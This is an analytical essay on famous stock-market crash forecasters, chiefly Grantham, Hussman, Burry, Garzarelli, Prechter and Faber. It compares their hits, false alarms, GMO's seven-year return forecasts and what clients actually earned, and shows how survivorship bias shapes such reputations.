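Jeremy Grantham also told investors when to return to the market, which was missing from the 1996 warnings about US shares. His firm, GMO, started buying in October 2008, five months too early. In *Reinvesting When Terrified* (2009), Grantham urged investors to write down a schedule of purchases and get their committees to approve it in advance, because people who have escaped a crash tend to hold cash until prices have recovered. He put the fair value of the S&P 500 at 900, 30% above its price (Credit Writedowns, *More bullishness from Jeremy Grantham*, 2009). GMO dates *Reinvesting When Terrified* 10 March 2009, one day after the index's lowest close. A year later the index was almost 60% higher.

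#### Three warnings between 2020 and 2022

In June 2020 Grantham and GMO's head of asset allocation, Ben Inker, told investors to sell. GMO cut its main fund's net share holdings by almost half, to 25%. By November the fund was 14 percentage points behind the S&P 500 for the year, and clients had withdrawn $2.2 billion in ten months, according to Bloomberg's *Grantham’s Bear Market Call Tests Patience of GMO Fund Investors*.

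In the January 2021 letter, Grantham guessed that the bubble would last until late spring or early summer at the longest. The S&P 500 peaked in January 2022. By Grantham's own test, a bearish call succeeds if investors who sold are glad at some later point that they did. He expected this to be true of investors who had sold in midsummer 2020.

They haven't reached it yet. The S&P 500's lowest close since then was 3,577, in October 2022, about 15% above its level at the end of June 2020. Even allowing for interest on cash, the index would have to lose more than half its value from the 4 December 2026 close for them to be glad they left. Those who left on the day of the January 2021 letter were slightly ahead on a few days in autumn 2022. But the test has no time limit, so no outcome can ever count against a call.

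The 2022 letter had much better timing. GMO's *Let The Wild Rumpus Begin* (2022) appeared 17 days after the S&P 500 peaked. Grantham put the index's trend value at about 2,500, compared with a price of nearly 4,700, and noted that every such bubble in a developed share market had fallen all the way back to trend. The S&P 500 fell 25% from its peak, about half the distance to his trend value. In July, after much of that fall, he thought the index could drop another 25%, according to Daniel's *Legendary investor Jeremy Grantham says stocks could plunge another 25%* (2022). It fell another 10%, and two years after the letter it was at a record high.

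Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, concedes that the 2021 peak is the first such case without a return to trend, and says this is because ChatGPT cut the decline short. He told Fortune (2026) that the giant technology companies lifted the market the day after ChatGPT appeared. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven weeks after the S&P 500's low, when the index had already gained 14%. The Nasdaq then fell by almost 9% in the month after the release. AI therefore can't explain why prices stopped falling in October, though it may well explain why they later went so high.

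In the Morningstar interview, Grantham says he has made only four calls to act immediately: to buy in 1982, sell in July 2008, buy in March 2009 and sell in January 2022. He says all his other warnings meant only that shares were expensive. The distinction is reasonable, and some critics ignore it, but his list omits his June 2020 advice to sell, which was as definite as the others and turned out to be wrong.

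#### AI and SpaceX

In January 2026 Grantham called AI a bubble but wrote that the usual signs of a top, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares, were "not yet evident". By late June he was calling it the biggest bubble in history and urging people to hold cash. *Billionaire who called dot-com crash warns of 'major collapse'* (Kim, 2026) reports that he answered "certainly" when asked about a collapse within a few years. *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks to a historic valuation peak* (Cabili, 2026) reports that he pointed to a US stock market worth 235% of the country's yearly output. Chip shares peaked in June and the main US indices in early October. The S&P 500's 12% fall isn't a collapse, but his forecast runs until about 2029.

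He was harsher still about SpaceX, a rocket and AI company that went public on 12 June at a value of about $1.77 trillion. Pringle (2026), in *Famed investor Jeremy Grantham says history will end up laughing at SpaceX*, quotes him calling it the "craziest IPO in the history of man". He put the chance of a crash at 90% or more, without giving its size or date. On 26 June the shares closed at $153.23, which was 32% below their high of ten days earlier, according to Miami Herald. That was still 14% above the listing price of $135 given in Fox Business' *Famed permabear warns SpaceX IPO could be laughed at in 50 years*.

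### Seven-year forecasts and what GMO's clients earned

CXO Advisory graded ten of Grantham's 52 calls since 2022 as right, about two fewer than expected from his bearish stance alone. His defenders could argue that weeks or months are too short to judge his calls, because his firm, GMO, forecasts returns over seven years.

GMO's forecasts assume that valuations will return to their long-term average within seven years. If shares cost twice the average multiple of earnings, the multiple has to halve, which takes 9.4% a year off the price (0.5^(1/7) is 0.906). If dividends and growth add 5% a year after inflation, the forecast is 0.906 × 1.05 − 1, or about −5% a year. In the late 1990s GMO allowed ten years for valuations to return to average, which makes the yearly loss smaller.

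These forecasts have dates and numbers, so anyone can check them. My Money Blog checked those for July 2013. Eckett's *'Everything looks expensive or horribly expensive'* gives the forecasts for the end of 2016 and 2017, and the results come from index returns.

| Date of the forecast | Forecast yearly return of large US companies, after inflation | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | −2.1% | 9.9% |
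| End of 2016 | −3.1% | about 9.6% |
| End of 2017 | −4.4% | about 9.9% |
| June 2021 | −8.0% | Runs to mid-2028 |

These GMO forecasts missed by 12 to 14 percentage points each time. A constant forecast of 6.5%, the long-run average printed on GMO's charts, would have missed by three or four. According to My Money Blog, the forecast for the end of 2010 was also far too low for US shares. The forecast periods overlap, so this is closer to two independent failures than to four.

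GMO's *7-Year Asset Class Real Return Forecasts* (2021) predicted that US shares would lose 8% a year, after inflation and with dividends included, which compounds to a 44% loss over seven years. The seven years are not over, but US shares have gained so much since June 2021 that they would now have to lose roughly 60% by the same measure for the forecast to come true.

GMO also ranked markets wrongly, and investors rely on such rankings to choose between markets. At the end of 2016, GMO expected emerging-market shares to earn 4.4% a year, far more than American shares. Emerging-market shares actually earned about 1.4% a year, eight percentage points less than American shares.

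The method had worked very well in the decade before. CXO Advisory's *GMO’s Stunningly Accurate Forecast?* examines GMO's ten-year forecasts of December 1999 for 11 kinds of asset. Their correlation with the actual returns was 0.94, and they were typically less than one percentage point too high. CXO Advisory objects that Grantham picked this example in 2010, knowing how it had turned out, and that GMO's website did not offer the data to judge its forecasts on average. Still, GMO made the forecast in advance, when it was most unpopular. Grantham also recalls that the seven-year forecast for US shares in March 2009 was 12% a year, and they did even better.

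So the forecasts were good only when valuations returned to their old average, and terrible otherwise. Grantham told Morningstar that the US market had never sold for more than 21 times earnings, its 1929 level, until late 1997, and has hardly ever sold for less since. He thinks monopolies have allowed profit margins to stay high where competition would once have pushed them down. By 2019 GMO was using a second set of forecasts, which assumed that low interest rates had permanently raised valuations. Inker still guessed that the old averages would return, but he was much less confident than in 2000.

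GMO's clients did better than the forecasts would suggest. The firm started its Benchmark-Free strategy, which can hold whatever it likes, in 2001. GMO (2025) reports the results after fees:

| | Yearly return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-Free | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| World shares | 7.6% | 15.5% |
| S&P 500 | 9.3% | 15.0% |

Using Graham and Harvey's method for newsletters, the strategy can fairly be compared with a fixed mix of the S&P 500 and Treasury bills that has the same volatility. That mix would have held about 55% in shares and earned roughly 6% a year, so the strategy beat it by more than 1.5 percentage points a year. The strategy also met its target of five points above inflation.

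Clients' returns depended heavily on when they joined. The strategy began when the assets GMO liked were unusually cheap. By October 2020 its holdings had fallen to $6.6 billion, less than half the 2015 figure. GMO calls its small allocation to US shares its "most damaging misstep". GMO's *Global Asset Allocation Strategy* (2026) shows the same pattern for an older strategy, which returned 7.9% a year over the ten years to June 2026, against 8.9% for its benchmark, but 8.7% a year since it started, against 8.1%.

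### John Hussman

Few forecasters have made two better calls than Hussman, a former economics professor. On 7 March 2000 he wrote that a return to normal ratios of price to revenue would require "an 83% plunge in tech stocks". The Nasdaq 100 peaked that month and had lost 83% by October 2002. In November 2007, a month after the S&P 500 peaked, he expected a recession, and one began the next month.

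John Hussman's Strategic Growth Fund opened in July 2000. It owns shares but can offset their market risk with options and futures to limit losses when the market falls. The fund lost 9% in 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 37%. An investor who bought in at the opening had about doubled their money by the end of 2008, while the index was down almost 30%, including dividends.

Hussman then missed the recovery. Shares looked cheap to him in late 2008, but he kept the fund hedged while he developed a method that would also have survived the 1930s. In spring 2012 he ranked that moment among the worst times to invest in a century of data, but the S&P 500 never fell more than about 10% below its level then. In 2018 he expected the index to lose two-thirds of its value. It briefly fell about 20% below its 2018 level during the pandemic and has since more than doubled.

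Hussman's fund lost roughly half its value during the 2010s, erasing nearly all its earlier gains, while the S&P 500 more than tripled with dividends. Most clients did worse than the fund's full history implies because they invested after its success in 2008. Its assets peaked at over $6 billion around 2010, just before the losses. Since 2022, CXO Advisory has graded seven of Hussman's 41 calls as right, fewer than the nine or ten that someone who always predicted a decline would have gotten right.

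### Michael Burry

Burry, a doctor who became a fund manager, started buying credit default swaps on subprime mortgage bonds in May 2005. The buyer of such a swap pays a yearly premium and collects if the bond defaults. Someone who pays 2% a year to insure $100 of bonds for three years can lose at most $6 and gain up to $100, so the buyer's loss is limited, unlike a short seller's.

Investors who bet on a crash can lose their clients before it comes, as Michael Lewis describes in *The Big Short* (2010). Michael Burry's firm, Scion Capital, bought credit default swaps that would pay out if subprime mortgage bonds failed. Scion lost 18% in 2006 while the S&P 500 rose by more than 10%. The swaps had no public price, and the banks that had sold them also decided what they were worth each month. Investors demanded their money back, which would have forced Burry to sell the swaps before they paid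 out. He refused to let them withdraw the part tied up in the swaps, and some threatened to sue. The bonds began to collapse in early 2007, and the bet made about $700 million for those investors. From November 2000 to June 2008, Scion returned 489% after fees, compared with about 2% for the S&P 500.

His later warnings were shorter and less consistent. In June 2021 he wrote of the greatest speculative bubble of all time and said small investors in cryptocurrencies and meme shares (shares that soar on internet enthusiasm) faced the "mother of all crashes". Bitcoin rose for five more months and then lost more than three-quarters of its value. The S&P 500 never fell more than about 15% below its level on the day of that warning. On 31 January 2023 he posted one word, "Sell". Two months later, with the index almost unchanged, he wrote that he had been wrong. By the end of the year the index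 was 17% higher than when he posted "Sell".

In November 2025, news reports relied on filings that made Burry's bet against AI look far bigger than it was. The filings showed options on $912 million of Palantir shares, but Burry said he had paid about $9.2 million for them. The options gave him the right to sell the shares at $50 in 2027. Palantir was then trading at around $200, so the price had to fall by roughly three-quarters before the options would be worth exercising. Burry closed his firm to outside money that month and began a newsletter.

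His argument there, like Wang and Chen's revenue test, depends on how long chips last. A company that spends $300 billion on equipment and spreads the cost over six years deducts $50 billion a year from profits, but it should deduct $100 billion a year if the chips last only three. Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In January 2026 he also disclosed a bet against Oracle. By late November Oracle was 60% below its high and Nvidia 48%, so prices have moved in his favour. Whether he made money depends on which options he held and when he sold them, and his public statements don't give enough detail to tell.

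### Garzarelli, Prechter and Faber since 1987

Garzarelli, an analyst at the brokerage Shearson Lehman, predicted an imminent collapse on television about a week before 19 October 1987. The Dow had already fallen about 9% from its August peak when she made the prediction, and it then lost another 30%. The mutual fund Shearson had given her to run that summer avoided the crash but afterwards fell behind the market. The firm, by then Lehman Brothers, dismissed her in 1994.

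On 23 July 1996 Elaine Garzarelli told clients to sell because shares could fall 15 to 25% from their peak. The Dow closed that day at 5,347, its low for the summer, and ended the year 21% higher. William Sherden's *The Fortune Sellers* (1998) counts five of 13 market forecasts she made between 1987 and 1996 as right.

Prechter publishes a newsletter based on Elliott wave theory, which holds that crowd psychology moves prices in repeating patterns. He was correctly bullish for most of the 1980s, then told subscribers to get out of stocks on 5 October 1987, when the Dow was at 2,640. Two weeks later it was a third lower. He then concluded that a historic decline had begun and forecast a Dow of about 400. In 1995 he published a book, *At the Crest of the Tidal Wave*, predicting a great bear market, but the Dow more than doubled in the next five years.

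He made another excellent call in July 2007, when he advised speculators to bet heavily on a fall. He told them to close the bet in February 2009, two weeks before the low. Taken alone, his calls in 1987 and 2007–09 make his record look much better than it is. In July 2010, with the Dow at 9,686, he told *The New York Times* that it would probably drop below 1,000 within five or six years. It almost doubled over that period instead. Swedroe (2019) reports that Bailey and colleagues' weighted grades put him last of 68 forecasters, at 17%, compared with 41% for Grantham and 39% for Faber.

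Faber, a Swiss investor who writes *The Gloom, Boom & Doom Report*, also told clients to sell shortly before the 1987 crash. He recommended US shares at the market's bottom in March 2009, so he isn't always bearish. In August 2013 he predicted a fall like the 1987 crash by the end of the year, but the S&P 500 rose 9%. In April 2014 he predicted a worse fall within twelve months, but the index rose 15%. CXO Advisory has graded 15 of his 52 calls since 2022 as right, almost exactly as many as he would have got right by taking his usual stance every time.

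Neither Prechter nor Faber built his name on a public fund, so there is no client return to set against the forecasts.

### Hits, false alarms and the people nobody remembers

For every investor, this section counts a warning as a hit if the assets it named fell within two years to at least 25% below their price on the day of the warning. A repeat within six months counts as part of the first warning. Lead time is the time from the warning to the peak, measured only for hits.

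| | Hits | False alarms | Average lead time | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantham | 2 (2000, 2007) | 5 | 4 months | AI shares, SpaceX |
| Hussman | 2 (2000, 2007) | 2 | None | – |
| Burry | 2 (2005, 2021) | 1 | About 12 months | AI shares |
| Garzarelli | 1 (1987) | 1 | 7 weeks after the peak | – |
| Prechter | 2 (1987, 2007) | 3 | 1 month | – |
| Faber | 1 (1987) | 2 | About 7 weeks after the peak | – |

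With a threshold of 20%, Grantham's January 2022 letter becomes a hit. Hussman's 2018 forecast does too, depending on the day, although a pandemic caused that fall and it was less than a third of what he had predicted. The two-year limit also makes the lead times look short. Grantham's warnings about Japan and about US shares in 1997 came at least two years before the peak, so they count as false alarms instead of raising his average lead time.

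The count of false alarms is certainly too low, because it can include only warnings with a clear date and target, and Hussman, Prechter and Faber issued many vaguer ones. Nearly all the correct calls are counted, because people keep retelling them.

The choice of names creates a larger bias, since each of the six is well known *because* of a hit. Suppose 200 prominent commentators each warn of a crash in one year out of ten, at random. The chance that one of them has warned before at least two of the three crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2008 is

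3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

which makes five or six people out of 200. Luck alone would therefore supply a list about as long as this one, with better records than several people on it. If the commentators warned every second year, 100 of them would qualify.

Investors who firmly predict a crash that doesn't come are forgotten. Harry Dent's *The Great Crash Ahead* came out in September 2011, when the Dow was at about 11,400, and the Dow has not closed below 10,600 since. If shares had halved in 2012, Dent would probably be on lists of people who predicted it. CXO Advisory suspects that journalists start quoting an expert after a dramatic success and stop after a series of failures, which would hide the failures of even once-famous experts.

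### Judging value, timing a fall and making money

Saying that somebody "called the crash" runs together three abilities, and the six have them in very different proportions.

Judging value means estimating what an asset will earn from its present price. The best examples are GMO's forecasts of December 1999 and Hussman's 83% estimate. Both used past average valuations as a guide, and both went badly wrong in the 2010s, when valuations stayed above those averages. That is some evidence that they had a sound method for one period rather than a lasting ability to judge value, though a long slump could still improve their records.

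Investors can time a crash correctly without any such estimate. Garzarelli and Prechter were right to within days in October 1987, but shares regained their old level within two years, so they had identified a good time to be out of the market rather than a market worth a third less than its price. Neither reliably repeated that success. Grantham, who calls picking the month or quarter of a peak "all but impossible", came within 17 days of a peak in 2022, but then expected a fall about twice as large as the one that followed.

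Making money also depends on how the investor bets and whether the clients stay. Burry was almost two years early and still made a large profit, because the swaps limited his losses and he could stop clients from withdrawing their money. Hussman was right about two crashes, but clients put most of the money into his fund before the decade when he was wrong.

GMO can act on its view of valuations without timing the market. In *It's Probably a Bubble, but There Is Plenty Else to Invest In*, Inker (2025) proposes owning cheaper shares elsewhere instead of holding cash until American shares fall. The firm's Global Asset Allocation strategy returned 24.3% in the year to June 2026, against 16.5% for its benchmark, while AI shares were still rising. But over the past decade, the same approach had cost clients a percentage point a year.
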